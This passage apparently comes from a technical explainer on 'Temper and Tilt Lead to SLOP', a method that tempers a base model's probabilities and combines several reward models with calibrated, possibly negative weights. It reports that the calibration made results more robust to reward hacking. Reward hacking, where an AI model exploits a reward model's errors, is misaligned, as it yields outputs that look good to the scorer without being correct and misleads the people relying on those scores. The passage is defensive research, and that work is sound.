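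*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* raises the base probabilities to a power before tilting, and combines several reward models or language models with adjustable weights. It sets the weights using a small set of prompts with known true rewards. A reward model that tends to score wrong answers above correct ones can receive a negative weight. In experiments on mathematics and questions about images, calibrating the weights this way made the combination more robust to reward hacking while preserving performance.

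The benefit of combining models depends on how different their errors are. In the paper's example with two possible answers and normally distributed scores, if each model alone is right 84% of the time, four models with independent errors are right 98% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models reach only 90%, and adding more can't raise accuracy above 92%. As described earlier, the calibration set can't correct an error that none of its samples contains.

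A power a above 1 also penalises unlikely candidates, because it is equivalent to adding a multiple of log π_ref(y) to the reward. If the running example had one ordinary response and one bad one, a = 1.5 would lower the crossover temperature from 0.036 to 0.024. But an ordinary long answer can be as unlikely as a bad one, in which case the penalty affects both equally and the crossover temperature doesn't change.
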